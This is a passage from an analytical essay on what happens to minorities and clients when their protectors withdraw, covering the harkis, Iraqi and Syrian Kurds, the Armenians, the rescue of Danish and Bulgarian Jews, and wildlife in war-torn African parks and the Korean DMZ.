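Several of the promised appointments have gone ahead. Euronews' *SDF leader now al-Sharaa's adviser as Syria's Kurdish force disbands* (2026) reports that al-Sharaa made Abdi a presidential adviser within days. The YPG's commander, Sipan Hamo, had been deputy defence minister for the eastern territories since March, according to The Straits Times' *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026). Some displaced people have also gone home. On 10 August, Reuters photographed Kurds returning to Ras al-Ain, which Turkey took in 2019.

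The Kurds have less political power than these posts suggest. The transitional parliament that took its oath in July had no member from the Democratic Union Party, which had led the Kurdish side through the civil war (Goldberg, Alhurra, 2026). Al-Sharaa was turning instead to a rival Kurdish bloc, the Kurdish National Council. Ilham Ahmed, who had run foreign relations for the old administration, said in October that integration had brought progress but that women were losing ground in state institutions. Karim (2026), in *Veteran politician calls for Kurdish rights to be enshrined in Syria's constitution*, reports that Ahmed wants the constitution to guarantee Kurdish rights.

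This matters because a president can revoke rights he granted by decree. *Syria's permanent constitution* (2026), from the Kurdish news agency ANHA, describes a provision for adopting a permanent constitution by the end of the transition. On 22 November, however, ANHA reported that the government had announced neither a committee to write it nor a timetable. Abdi gave up his independent army before getting a constitutional guarantee. Al-Sharaa may intend to keep his word, but if he or a successor changes course, the Kurds will have fewer ways to resist than they had in January.

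Schools and universities have become the main point of conflict. Rojava University says government forces raided its Qamishli campus in mid-November and used tear gas on a student gathering. Its account appears in *Rojava University condemns campus raid, forced integration* (2026), published by ANHA, an agency that was close to the old Kurdish administration. The same week, the United Nations called for faster progress on Kurdish representation and language rights. Turkey, by contrast, complains that integration has not gone far enough. Its ambassador told the Security Council on 16 November that integration must "go beyond changes in names and uniforms", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye says SDF integration in Syria falls short*.

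These disputes over schools, jobs and the constitution are much milder than what Iraqi Kurds suffered after the Algiers deal of 1975, but the SDF dissolved only three months ago. Iraq's worst reprisals came eight and thirteen years after the deal.

### The harkis

France's Algerian auxiliaries had no region of their own and, by the end, no weapons. France had ruled Algeria since 1830, and the National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence in November 1954. The French army recruited local Muslims to fight the FLN. The best known were the harkis, who served in mobile units, and the name now often covers all the auxiliaries. At least 200,000 men served at some point. Many were poor peasants who needed the pay. Others joined because the FLN had killed a relative, or because French officers pressured their village. Officers often assured them that France would never leave.

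President de Gaulle's government reached a settlement with the FLN at Évian on 18 March 1962, and a ceasefire began the next day. Both sides promised that nobody would suffer for what they had done or said before the ceasefire. The harkis had no part in the talks, and neither side set up a body to enforce the promise. France offered them a place in the regular army, a short civilian contract, or discharge with a bonus. Most took the discharge, handed in their weapons and went back to their villages, where everyone knew they had served France.

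In May the French armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, and the minister for Algerian affairs, Louis Joxe, forbade officers to bring harkis to France on their own initiative. Joxe ordered that any who arrived outside the official scheme be sent back to Algeria. Some officers disobeyed and smuggled their men out. The official scheme was slow and narrow, and harkis had to show they were in danger, which was often hard to do before they were attacked.

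The killings increased after independence in July. Some of the killers had fought in the FLN's war, while others had joined only after the ceasefire and could prove their loyalty by attacking a harki. Mobs also killed harkis' relatives. France still had far more than 80,000 soldiers in Algeria that summer. They had orders not to go out and rescue people, though many harkis found shelter inside French bases. De Gaulle's government feared that the settlement might collapse if French troops fought Algerians again, much as the British commander who kept the gates of Fort Miami shut in 1794 had feared starting a war. Ministers also worried that harkis in France would join the OAS, a terrorist group of French settlers and soldiers who opposed independence.

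These reasons do not fully explain why France tried to keep the harkis out, because bringing people out by ship required no fighting. About 650,000 European settlers crossed to France that year. De Gaulle told ministers in July that the word "repatriates" did not apply to Muslims, since they were not returning to the land of their fathers. A decree of 21 July let most Algerian Muslims keep French nationality only if they came to France and applied for it, so a harki who could not get passage also lost his citizenship.

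In September, Prime Minister Georges Pompidou softened the policy by ordering the transfer of harkis who had taken refuge with French forces. Around 90,000 people, including wives and children, eventually reached France.

### How many harkis died

Nobody kept a count of the auxiliaries who died after the ceasefire. In November 1962 the journalist Jean Lacouture wrote in *Le Monde* that more than 10,000 had. Many historians put the toll between 10,000 and 25,000, some military historians argue for 60,000 to 80,000, and harki associations have often used 150,000.

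The highest death toll is largely extrapolated from one district, Akbou, in the mountains east of Algiers, where the French sub-prefect, Jean-Marie Robert, reported one or two thousand deaths. Algeria had 72 such districts, and multiplying 2,000 by 72 gives 144,000. But Akbou had seen some of the worst fighting of the war, and there is no good reason to think every district was as violent. The lowest figures are probably too low, because they depend on deaths being reported to French officials or journalists, who were leaving the country.

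A French estimate from early 1962 put the number of Muslims committed to France, including soldiers, village guards and officials, at about 263,000. Deaths of 10,000 would be about 4% of that number, and 80,000 about 30%. These shares are rough because the dead included relatives not counted in the estimate. By any of the historians' figures, most of the people at risk survived. Many of the survivors remained in Algeria, where prison and insults were common and their children were called traitors too.

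### France's later admissions

Many of the families who reached France spent years in camps behind barbed wire, the last of which closed in 1975. French presidents admitted responsibility only decades later. In 2001 Jacques Chirac said that France had failed to save its children. François Hollande went further in September 2016 and recognised French governments' responsibility for abandoning the harkis, for the massacres of those who stayed behind and for the conditions in the camps. Emmanuel Macron asked the harkis for forgiveness in September 2021, and a law of February 2022 offered compensation to people who had lived in the camps.

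There is still no legal remedy for the abandonment. In 2018 France's highest administrative court awarded €15,000 to a harki's son for his childhood in the camps, but held that courts could not judge the decision to leave people in Algeria because it was part of conducting foreign relations. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that limit in 2024 but found the compensation for the camps too low. The presidents' admissions came after most of the harkis had died, and the compensation was for how France treated those it let in.

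### Arms, territory and exit

Each patron marked its clients for reprisal, but what followed depended heavily on what they still had when the patron stopped helping.

| Clients | Arms | Territory | Way out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harkis, 1962 | Handed in | None | Mostly closed | At least 10,000 deaths |
| Iraqi Kurds, 1975 | Kept, but supplies ended | Lost within weeks | Iran, which sent many back | Forced removal, later mass killing |
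| Iraqi Kurds, 1991 | Kept | Lost, then regained | Iran and the Turkish border | Lasting self-rule |
| Syrian Kurds, 2026 | Merged into the army in their own brigades | Kurdish areas held until the deal | Little used | Posts and a decree on rights |

Arms helped most when the clients could keep using them without the patron. Barzani had tens of thousands of fighters in 1975, but he had built his defence around Iranian guns. In 1991 the Kurds had lighter weapons and also lost their cities, but they could hold mountain country under a no-fly zone. The SDF lost Raqqa and the oilfields despite its arms, though these probably helped protect the Kurdish areas from an assault.

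The pattern is less neat than the table suggests, because the enemies also differed. The FLN had just won its war outright and had little to fear from France, whereas Saddam had just lost a war and al-Sharaa was looking for foreign money and recognition. If the harkis had kept their rifles, they might have deterred some mobs, or provoked the FLN's army to attack whole villages while French troops were still under orders to stay in their bases.

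The evidence that a way out protects clients is stronger, because almost all the harkis who reached France escaped the killings. A way out was also the help a departing patron could most easily have given. When Saddam's tanks entered Erbil in 1996, the United States chose not to fight for the city. Over the next few months it moved about 6,500 Iraqis, mostly Kurds who had worked for it or for aid groups, through Turkey to Guam, then resettled them in the United States.

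## Minorities with protectors abroad and at home: Armenians and Jews

Unlike the harkis, most of the Armenians whom the Ottoman government deported and killed from 1915 had never served a foreign power. They were mainly farmers, craftsmen and traders, and many of their sons were in the Ottoman army. But foreign governments had been promising to protect them for almost forty years, and one of those governments, Russia, was now at war with the Ottoman Empire.

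The Armenians were Christians, and many lived in the Ottoman Empire's eastern provinces, near the Russian border, among larger numbers of Kurds and Turks. Mylonas notes in *The Politics of Nation-Building* (2013) that Ottoman officials had long considered them the most loyal of the empire's religious communities. Unlike the Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians, the Armenians had not rebelled by the late nineteenth century.

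### Article 61

Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1878 and occupied part of the Armenian highlands. The first peace treaty linked the withdrawal of Russian troops to reforms there. Britain feared Russian expansion and insisted on a new treaty, which the powers negotiated in Berlin that summer. Under Article 61, the Ottoman government promised to carry out reforms in the Armenian provinces and to protect Armenians from Kurdish and Circassian attacks. It would report its progress to Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia, which would supervise the reforms.

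The Russian troops left most of the area without waiting for the reforms. The article set no penalty for failure, and each of the six powers could leave enforcement to the other five. Britain was in an especially awkward position because it had just promised to defend the sultan's Asian lands against Russia in exchange for the use of Cyprus. An Armenian delegation had gone to Berlin, but the congress did not let it speak. Its leader, the clergyman Mkrtich Khrimian, said afterwards that other nations had brought iron ladles to the stew pot and he had brought a paper one.

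In 1894 Armenians in the mountain district of Sasun refused to pay Kurdish chiefs on top of their government taxes, and Ottoman troops and Kurdish irregulars massacred them. Britain, France and Russia responded with a reform plan, which Sultan Abdul Hamid II accepted in October 1895. Over the next few weeks mobs attacked Armenians in town after town, often with help from soldiers or local officials. Estimates of the number killed between 1894 and 1896 range from about 80,000 to 300,000.

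The reforms were not carried out. According to *The Armenian Crisis, 1912-1914* (Davison 1948), Russia did not press for them because it was busy suppressing its own Armenians. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wanted the power to send warships to Constantinople, but his cabinet refused, and warships could not have reached the Armenian highlands in any case.

In August 1896, a few dozen Armenian revolutionaries seized the Ottoman Bank in Constantinople to make the European powers intervene. European diplomats negotiated safe passage to France for the surviving raiders. Meanwhile, mobs killed some 6,000 Armenians in the city, almost none of whom had anything to do with the raid.

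### The agreement of February 1914

The Ottoman Empire lost almost all its European territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Several times, a Christian population had complained, the great powers had demanded reforms, and the province had eventually broken away. When Russia revived the Armenian question in 1913, the Young Turks, the nationalists who now ran the government, expected to lose the east in the same way.

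Germany helped the Ottomans weaken Russia's first draft. The grand vizier and a Russian diplomat signed the final agreement on 8 February 1914. It covered seven provinces and roughly half of Asia Minor, according to *Reform or cataclysm?* (2015), and divided them into two regions, each under a European inspector-general. The paper calls the agreement a fragile but central part of any future in which Muslims and Christians lived together as equals.

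This plan was more practical than Article 61 because it put named people in charge, a Dutchman and a Norwegian, but neither had troops of his own. The Norwegian had only just reached Van, in the far east of the empire, when war broke out in Europe and the Ottoman government recalled him. The government cancelled the agreement in December 1914, several weeks after joining the war on Germany's side.

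### How the war turned sponsorship into a danger

Both empires wanted to use the Armenians. In August 1914 Young Turk envoys asked the main Armenian party to start a revolt among Russia's Armenians. The party refused, but said Armenians on both sides of the border would do their duty as citizens. Russia formed volunteer units of several thousand Armenians, most of them Russian subjects. Many more Armenians served in the Ottoman army.

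Russia destroyed an Ottoman army at Sarikamish that winter, and Ottoman leaders blamed the defeat on Armenian treachery. In April 1915 the Armenians of Van, who knew of killings in nearby villages, barricaded their quarter and held out until Russian troops arrived in May. The government presented this as part of a general revolt. It arrested Armenian leaders in Constantinople on 24 April, the day before British and French forces landed at Gallipoli, and then deported Armenians from most of the empire towards the Syrian desert. Soldiers, gendarmes and irregulars killed huge numbers along the way, and many others died of hunger and disease. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, out of a pre-war population of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million.

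Fear of Russia cannot explain all of this. The government deported women and children, and it emptied towns in western Anatolia, hundreds of miles from the Russian front. It also killed Armenian soldiers after disarming them and putting them in labour battalions. Nationalist ideas about a Turkish homeland, anger over the Balkan defeats and the chance to seize Armenian property all contributed. But Russian sponsorship let the government describe all Armenians as part of the enemy's army, although most had never had contact with Russians.

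Mylonas argues that growing Russian and later French support for the Armenians changed how Ottoman rulers saw them, while the empire was changing from a state of many peoples into one whose rulers wanted a single nation. He rejects two simpler accounts, that the Young Turks had planned for decades to eliminate the Armenians and that Armenian armed groups provoked the genocide to force foreign intervention.

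On 24 May 1915, Britain, France and Russia declared that they would hold Ottoman officials personally responsible for the massacres of Armenians. They were already at war with the empire, so they had little left to threaten it with. Germany, the Ottomans' ally and supplier, had far more influence. The German ambassador wanted to denounce the killings publicly, but Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg decided that keeping the alliance mattered more than whether the Armenians perished.

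### Mylonas's theory

Mylonas's theory concerns a host state, a minority within it and, in some cases, a foreign power that supports the minority. Mylonas predicts how the host will treat the minority based on whether the foreign power is the host's ally or enemy, and whether the host accepts the existing international order or wants to overturn it, for example to regain lost land.

| Minority's foreign backer | Host accepts the existing order | Host wants to overturn it |
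|---|---|---|
| None | Assimilation | Assimilation |
| Ally | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| Enemy | Assimilation, by moving settlers in | Exclusion |

Accommodation lets the minority keep its own schools, language or religious institutions, while assimilation presses it to adopt the majority's identity. Exclusion covers segregation, deportation and mass killing. By this account, the Armenians were in the worst position in 1915, because their host state had just lost a great deal of land and one of its enemies backed them.

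Mylonas tested the theory on the Balkan states after the First World War, which were similar in many ways but treated their minorities very differently. The results in the chapter *Cross-National Variation* fitted the predictions well. Neither a minority's size nor having a homeland elsewhere made a significant difference to how it was treated. Once Mylonas accounted for foreign backing, Christian states were no more likely to exclude Muslims, their former rulers, than to exclude other minorities.

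According to E-International Relations' review of *The Politics of Nation-Building*, the theory got 19% of the Balkan cases wrong. For instance, it predicted that states would try to assimilate most Jewish communities, which had no foreign backer, but governments accommodated them. The review also describes how Serbia excluded Albanians until 1915, tried to assimilate them after 1918, accommodated them briefly around 1924 and then went back to assimilation. Differences of religion and language cannot explain such quick changes, since the people stayed the same.

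But foreign powers do not choose minorities at random. They tend to back large groups near borders, which a nervous government might fear even without foreign backing. The finding that size did not matter partly answers this objection. A bigger weakness for the Armenian case is that exclusion is a broad category. Mylonas also uses it for the American internment of Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, which was unjust but not a genocide. The theory helps explain why the Ottoman government turned on the Armenians, but is much less useful for explaining why it killed so many of them.

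The massacres of the 1890s also don't fit the pattern well. The Ottoman Empire was not at war with any of the six powers, and Russia, the most dangerous of them, was doing little for the Armenians. The sultan seems to have feared what foreign interest in them might lead to. A state's fear of a foreign backer can therefore endanger a minority even when the backer has given it almost nothing.

Mylonas advises governments that want to help a minority in an enemy state to either commit whatever resources the minority needs or stay out. The powers got involved on behalf of the Armenians but didn't commit the resources they needed.

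### Can the hope of rescue make things worse?

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Kuperman argues that even well-meant promises of rescue can lead to massacres. In insurance, "moral hazard" is the tendency of people protected against a loss to take more risks, as when someone with theft insurance parks on a worse street. Kuperman argues that a minority expecting foreign rescue may likewise start a revolt it could not win alone, and that the rescue often comes too late to prevent reprisals.

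Suppose that a minority's leaders value independence at 100 and expect a revolt to bring reprisals that they count as a loss of 20. If they have a 5% chance of winning alone, revolt is worth 5 − 20, or −15, so they stay quiet. Now suppose they see a 30% chance that a foreign power will win the war for them. Their chance of success rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and revolt is worth 13.5. The reprisals happen whether or not the foreign power intervenes, and the villagers who suffer them might count them as a greater loss than the leaders do.

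Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders in each of two former Yugoslav territories. In early 1992, Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice accepted the outline of a European plan that would have given them cantons covering 44% of the land, and twice withdrew their acceptance. They expected Serb forces to attack if Bosnia became independent as a single state. The man in charge of buying their weapons told Kuperman they knew they were "very, very, very weak" but were counting on foreign help. Serb forces took about 70% of Bosnia within weeks, and the war killed about 100,000 people. The 1995 peace divided the country in a broadly similar way to the plan the Muslims had turned down.

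In Kosovo, Albanian rebels began a full-scale revolt in 1998, expecting that Serbian retaliation would bring in NATO. NATO intervened in 1999, but by then the conflict had grown into a war that killed about 10,000 people. The rebels told Kuperman they had no regrets.

One objection to this claim is that a government can see the same threat of intervention as the rebels can, so it ought to offer them better terms instead of fighting. Kuperman answers that each side may believe what suits it, or that the government may fight to discourage other minorities. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) points out that failing to intervene can also cause conflict, because governments then have less to fear. In *The Road to Hell?* (2013), Kydd and Straus built a model to weigh how far the prospect of intervention deters governments against how far it encourages rebels.

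The Bosnian evidence can also be read another way. Some Muslim leaders feared that dividing the country into cantons would itself start the ethnic cleansing, and nobody can know whether they were wrong. Interviews conducted years later may also misstate what people expected in 1992, though Kuperman checked them against press reports and the accounts of political opponents. Kuperman does not claim that the theory covers every case, and accepts that intervention has saved thousands of lives. The paper also cites a 1995 survey in which only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were in serious armed revolt, so hopes of rescue rarely lead to revolt.

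Kuperman's argument closely fits the bank raid of 1896 and the Kurdish uprising of 1991. It fits the genocide of 1915 badly, because most Armenians did not revolt and the government deported them from places where nobody had revolted. Even when rebels hope to provoke reprisals, the government is responsible for the civilians it kills.

Kuperman also warns that a weak protecting force may be worse than none, because people take fewer precautions. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops took Srebrenica, a United Nations "safe area" that a few hundred Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

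### Denmark, October 1943

Danish Jews had protectors who lived among them and knew how to get them out. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, learned when the round-up would happen and told Danish politicians on 28 September. The politicians told Jewish leaders, and Rabbi Marcus Melchior warned people at the synagogue the next morning. By the night of 1 October, most Jews had left their homes.

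The German police caught fewer than 300 Jews that night. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Danes Help Jews Escape to Neutral Sweden* reports that Danish police generally refused to cooperate and sometimes ignored Jews they found in hiding. Neighbours, doctors and clergy hid people until they could reach the coast. Sweden, still neutral, announced on the radio that it would take everyone in. The strait between Denmark and Sweden is less than five kilometres wide at its narrowest.

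Danish fishermen ferried about 7,000 Jews and close to 700 non-Jewish relatives to safety in little more than three weeks, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rescue of Danish Jews, fall 1943*. Many fishermen charged a lot for the trip, and other Danes raised money for those who could not pay. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Flight and Rescue of the Jews of Denmark* gives the Jews themselves much of the credit because they acted so quickly.

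The Danes were also lucky in their occupiers. Werner Best, the senior German official, had proposed the round-up, but he wanted to keep Denmark quiet and productive. Historians disagree about whether he intended the warning to leak. German patrol boats did little to stop the crossings. The Gestapo could succeed when it made an effort, as in the fishing village of Gilleleje, where it found about 80 Jews in a church loft after a tip-off.

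Danish officials kept asking about the Danish Jews in the Theresienstadt ghetto and sent them parcels, and the Germans agreed not to send them on to Auschwitz. About 120 of Denmark's roughly 7,800 Jews (about 1.5%) died in the ghetto or while trying to escape.

Norway also borders Sweden, but its Jews did much worse than Denmark's. In the autumn of 1942 Norwegian police arrested Jews on German orders, and the Germans shipped most of them to Germany. Fewer than 40 of the roughly 770 Jews deported from Norway survived. About 1,000 others escaped to Sweden, many with the resistance's help. Norway had a collaborationist government, and its Jews had less warning than Denmark's. By October 1943 the Danes also knew what had happened in Norway.

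### Bulgaria's two borders

Bulgaria was Germany's ally and had its own army, police, parliament and antisemitic laws. In 1941 Germany let Bulgaria occupy Thrace, in northern Greece, and most of Yugoslav Macedonia. The Bulgarian government offered citizenship to most people in these territories but not to Jews.

In February 1943 a Bulgarian official agreed with Germany to deport 20,000 Jews. Bulgaria's new territories had only about 12,000, so the plan secretly included some 8,000 from Bulgaria proper. The official's secretary leaked the plan. Jews from the town of Kyustendil and some of their neighbours alerted Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, who represented the town. On 9 March, Peshev and several colleagues confronted the interior minister, who suspended the deportations from Bulgaria proper. Peshev then got 42 other deputies to sign a protest, and was removed as deputy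 speaker for it. Leaders of the Bulgarian Orthodox Church also objected to the deportations.

Bulgarian police and soldiers had already begun arresting Jews in the new territories, and nobody stopped them. They handed 11,343 people from Thrace, Macedonia and the nearby district of Pirot to the Germans, who murdered almost all of them at Treblinka. The last train from Macedonia left on 29 March, twelve days after the date on Peshev's letter.

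The roughly 48,000 Jews of Bulgaria proper escaped deportation. Germany asked for them again in May, but King Boris sent most of Sofia's Jews to the provinces instead and said he needed the men to build roads. Many lost their homes and livelihoods. The king's motives are disputed, and the German defeat at Stalingrad that winter gave him good reason to think Germany might lose. Still, the protests came before the reversal of 9 March, and Jews were deported from the territories where there were no effective protests.

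### Who hid Jews in the Netherlands and Belgium

Jews in occupied countries had to rely on hiding places if they had neither a government that could refuse to hand them over nor a short crossing to safety. In the Netherlands, 27% of the 140,000 Jews survived, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France (Voeten, *How religious minorities helped rescue Jews in the Netherlands during the Holocaust*). Dutch antisemitism had been relatively modest before the war, so prejudice alone cannot explain the difference.

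Survival also varied greatly within the Netherlands. In one town where Catholic networks helped Jews, 42% of them survived, compared with 22% in a similar town without such a network. In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, Braun (2016) examined whether religious minorities were more likely to protect a persecuted group. The study covered 93% of Dutch Jews, mapping where they lived and where the churches were, and recording who evaded deportation.

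Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived near a minority church, meaning a Catholic church in a mostly Protestant region or a Protestant church in a mostly Catholic one. Because the pattern held for both, neither church's doctrine is likely to explain it. Braun's 2019 book, *Protectors of pluralism*, extends the study to Belgium, where Protestants were the minority.

More tolerant towns may have had both more religious minorities and more rescuers, so Braun compared Jews within the same municipality, which removes differences between towns. Braun also used the spread of Catholicism from Delden, a missionary centre in the east, because that history had little to do with attitudes to Jews in 1942. These checks make the result much more convincing than a simple correlation, though people living near a minority church may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

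Braun gives two reasons for the pattern. Members of a minority may have felt more sympathy for another threatened group because they too depended on the majority's tolerance. They could also hide people with less risk of an informer finding out, because their congregations were small and their members already relied on each other and mixed less with outsiders. Majority churches had many more members, including some who supported the Germans.

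Secrecy was vital because hiding could last for years. Of about 28,000 Jews who went into hiding in the Netherlands, the police caught roughly 12,000. In Denmark, most Jews had to hide for only a few days.

### Where sympathy stopped

Public sympathy did little to protect Jews from an occupier willing to shoot. In February 1941, after German police seized some 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam, tens of thousands of Dutch workers went on strike in protest. The Germans crushed the strike within days, and deportations to Auschwitz began in July 1942. The Bulgarian protesters were probably no braver, but they were appealing to a government that had its own police and could refuse the Germans.

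A single official with troops could sometimes stop deportations. In November 1916 the German general Liman von Sanders commanded the Ottoman forces around Smyrna, on the Aegean coast. He threatened to use soldiers against the police if they kept deporting the city's Armenians, and the deportations stopped. Germany's leaders had made no comparable threat on behalf of the Armenians in the east.

People without a protector where they lived needed an escape route, and few Armenians had one. When the Ottoman government ordered the deportation of several villages near the Mediterranean in 1915, about 4,000 people refused to go and climbed a mountain called Musa Dagh. They held off Ottoman troops for weeks until they signaled French warships, which took them to Egypt. France could save them because they were beside the sea. Most Armenians lived far inland, where the only foreign army that could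 reach them was Russia's, and many of the survivors in the east had fled behind its lines.

Protectors at home also limited whom they would help. Peshev's protest concerned Bulgaria's own Jewish subjects, and the Jews of Thrace and Macedonia had neither citizenship nor a deputy in Sofia. Between 1940 and 1943, while Danish Jews were still living at home, the Danish authorities expelled 21 stateless Jewish refugees to Germany, and most of them died in the camps. The Danish prime minister apologised for the expulsions in 2005.

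## Animals in human wars

The Jews of Kyustendil could ask a deputy in parliament for help, and the villagers on Musa Dagh could signal a French warship. Wild animals can run from an army, but they cannot ask for help, bargain, make threats or sign agreements. Governments protect them by setting aside parks and paying rangers to keep hunters out, and many people who will never see a wild elephant want elephants to exist. Wars show how well this protection lasts when the protectors have more urgent things to do.

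### Africa's parks, 1946 to 2010

Case studies had long shown that war can either help or harm wildlife. Elephants multiplied in what is now Zimbabwe during the Bush War of the 1970s, allegedly because the bush was too dangerous for ivory poachers. In Mozambique, war wiped out most of the large animals in the country's best-known park. Princeton ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle published the first estimate of the overall effect in *Nature* in January 2018.

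For Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for counts of the same species in the same protected area in at least two different years between 1946 and 2010. The search yielded 253 populations of 36 species of large plant-eaters, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries. Daskin calculated how fast each population had grown or shrunk between counts, then compared the results with databases of where and when people had fought.

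The study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Elephants, lions and other wild animals are exquisitely sensitive* (2018) counted an event as armed conflict if it killed at least one person and was part of an organised conflict that killed at least 25 people that year. It measured how often conflict affected a park separately from how many people died, so a park with a skirmish every year had a higher conflict frequency than one with a single battle that killed many people.

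In peaceful parks, the average population was stable. One year of conflict in twenty was enough to push the average into decline, or one in fifty in the data from 1989 onwards. Almost every population in the parks with the most frequent conflict was shrinking. Conflict frequency predicted population trends better than any other factor in the study. Animal size, park size, drought, mineral deposits, corruption and the number of people killed had no detectable effect.

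Daskin and Pringle inferred that most of the damage to wildlife comes indirectly, because even a small conflict can disrupt livelihoods and stop the work of protecting a park. If shells and crossfire were killing most of the animals, parks where more people died in the fighting should have lost more animals, but they did not.

Hugh Possingham, a conservation scientist who was not involved in the study, suggested that minor conflicts may also be a symptom of wider social breakdown, which would harm wildlife even without fighting. The study's null results for corruption and governance are some evidence against this, but such measures usually describe whole countries and can miss one lawless district.

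The parks with good counts are also not typical. Daskin and Pringle (2022), in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, note that five countries supply 81% of the data on large African mammals in a widely used global database. They expect that animals outside parks did even worse in wars, but hardly anyone has counted them. A 2021 global analysis they describe found that about 80% of land mammal and bird species had armed conflict somewhere in their range between 1989 and 2018. Among threatened species, this overlap was correlated with falling numbers.

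### Rifles, ivory and missing rangers

Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues (2020), in *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, asked local hunters around Quiçama National Park in Angola to recall how common each species was before, during and after the civil war of 1975 to 2002. By their account, 20 of 26 species declined during the war. As causes, all of the hunters mentioned the spread of automatic rifles, 70% mentioned the park's loss of its budget for anti-poaching patrols, and 69% mentioned military bases inside the protected area. Memories of events decades earlier are imprecise, but nobody was surveying the animals at the time.

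The hunters killed the largest animals first and turned to smaller ones as these ran out. The smallest species held steady throughout the war.

Ivory gives armed groups another reason to hunt, since they can trade it for weapons. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (Beyers, Hart and colleagues, 2011) found that elephant numbers in the Okapi Reserve, a protected forest in the Democratic Republic of Congo, fell by nearly half around the time of the civil war. Government soldiers sometimes poach too. In *Wildlife declines where wars rage*, Daskin recounts how a wildlife technician who helped reopen a Mozambican park in 1994 had to confiscate AK-47s from soldiers who were hunting with them.

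Protecting animals also makes enemies. More than 150 rangers in eastern Congo have been killed at work since 1980. Daskin and Pringle report that charcoal producers controlled by militias in the same region killed endangered mountain gorillas to undermine Virunga National Park. Although the gorillas were no threat to the charcoal trade, they were killed because the park threatened it.

Even so, few populations in the 2018 study disappeared completely. The hunters mostly wanted meat or money and had no reason to kill every animal. As a species becomes scarce, finding the next animal takes longer, and hunters do better by switching to something else, as they did in Angola. Some animals also live in places that people struggle to reach.

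This protection fails if a single animal is worth a long search. The northern white rhino, whose horn sells for a very high price, had its last wild population in Congo's Garamba National Park. Anti-poaching work there broke down during the wars of the 1990s, and the population died out. By 2022 only two northern white rhinos were left, both females in captivity in Kenya.

### Gorongosa

Gorongosa National Park in central Mozambique had some of the densest wildlife in Africa when the ecologist Ken Tinley surveyed it from the air between 1968 and 1972. Mozambique's civil war began in 1977, and much of the fighting took place in and around the park. Soldiers, rebels and hungry civilians hunted there until the war ended in 1992, and poor residents kept hunting for years afterwards.

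*War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compiles 15 aerial counts made over fifty years. In the mid-1990s, the total weight of nine large plant-eating species per square kilometre was 96% lower than before the war. A loss of that size can happen without a sudden massacre, since a population that shrinks by 14% a year loses 90% of its animals in fifteen years.

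Buffalo had been the most numerous of the nine. The park had about 14,000 in 1972, according to Club of Mozambique, and surveys at the end of the war found 15, according to National Geographic. A few more probably survived. The 1994 survey covered only about 4% of the valley floor, so it could easily have missed a small herd.

The recovery sped up after 2004, when an American charity, the Carr Foundation, began a long-term project with the Mozambican government to restore the park. They rebuilt the ranger service and paid for schools, clinics and jobs for the people living nearby. By 2010 the nine species had regained more than half their combined pre-war weight, and by 2018 about 95%. Most of this was natural growth, because the project brought in only 465 plant-eaters. In October 2024 the park counted 110,513 large animals, the most it has ever recorded, including 2,748 crocodiles (Gorongosa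 National Park (2025)).

The recovery was uneven across species. Before the war, elephants, hippos and buffalo made up almost nine-tenths of the total weight. In 2018 they made up less than a quarter, and waterbuck, a mid-sized antelope, made up three-quarters. Stalmans and colleagues suggest that more waterbuck survived because they can live all year on the floodplain, where people cannot go for months at a time and there are few trees to tie snares to. The 2024 count found 1,958 buffalo, a seventh of the 1972 figure, even though the project had brought in about 200. Lions were the only large predators to persist through the war.

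Pringle, who sits on the project's board, thinks other war-damaged parks could recover in the same way. Rwanda's Akagera National Park offers some support. It lost its lions in the aftermath of the 1994 genocide and later brought in new ones. In July 2026, a survey found six previously unrecorded elephants, bringing the park's total to at least 150 (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). But both parks had peace, outside money and managers who stayed for many years. In Quiçama, where people kept their rifles and the park got little support, most large species had still not recovered when the hunters were interviewed.

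A herd's recovery also doesn't mean that the individual animals in it fared well. Gorongosa's managers want a working ecosystem, so they have brought in leopards, hyenas and wild dogs, which kill antelopes. Reedbuck and warthog numbers have since fallen, partly because of predators, and the park presents this as a healthy sign. Its managers care about animals, but they don't try to keep each one alive, as a doctor does with patients. People would not call it a success if a human population lost 96% of its members and grew back over a generation.

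### The Korean demilitarised zone

The armistice of July 1953 left a strip of land about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide between North and South Korea. Mines, fences and two large armies have kept nearly everyone out of it since. White-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and long-tailed gorals (small goat-like animals) live there. All three species are at risk elsewhere, and neither government set out to protect them.

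In the game of two rivals and a buffer, a rival stays out of the buffer if the extra loss from moving in is large enough. Either Korea would risk a major war by occupying the demilitarized zone, so both stay out. This protects the animals living there without either side having to care about them.

Wildlife protection in the Korean demilitarized zone depends on two governments that control their own soldiers. In Congo and Angola, war brought armed and hungry people into the parks, while in Korea the armies keep such people out. There has also been little fighting in the zone since 1953, so it is better evidence about a stalemate between strong states than about war, and such stalemates are rare. A study of tropical forests from 1992 to 2015 found that places with conflict lost forest two to four times as fast as peaceful ones, though it did not adjust for differences such as population density.

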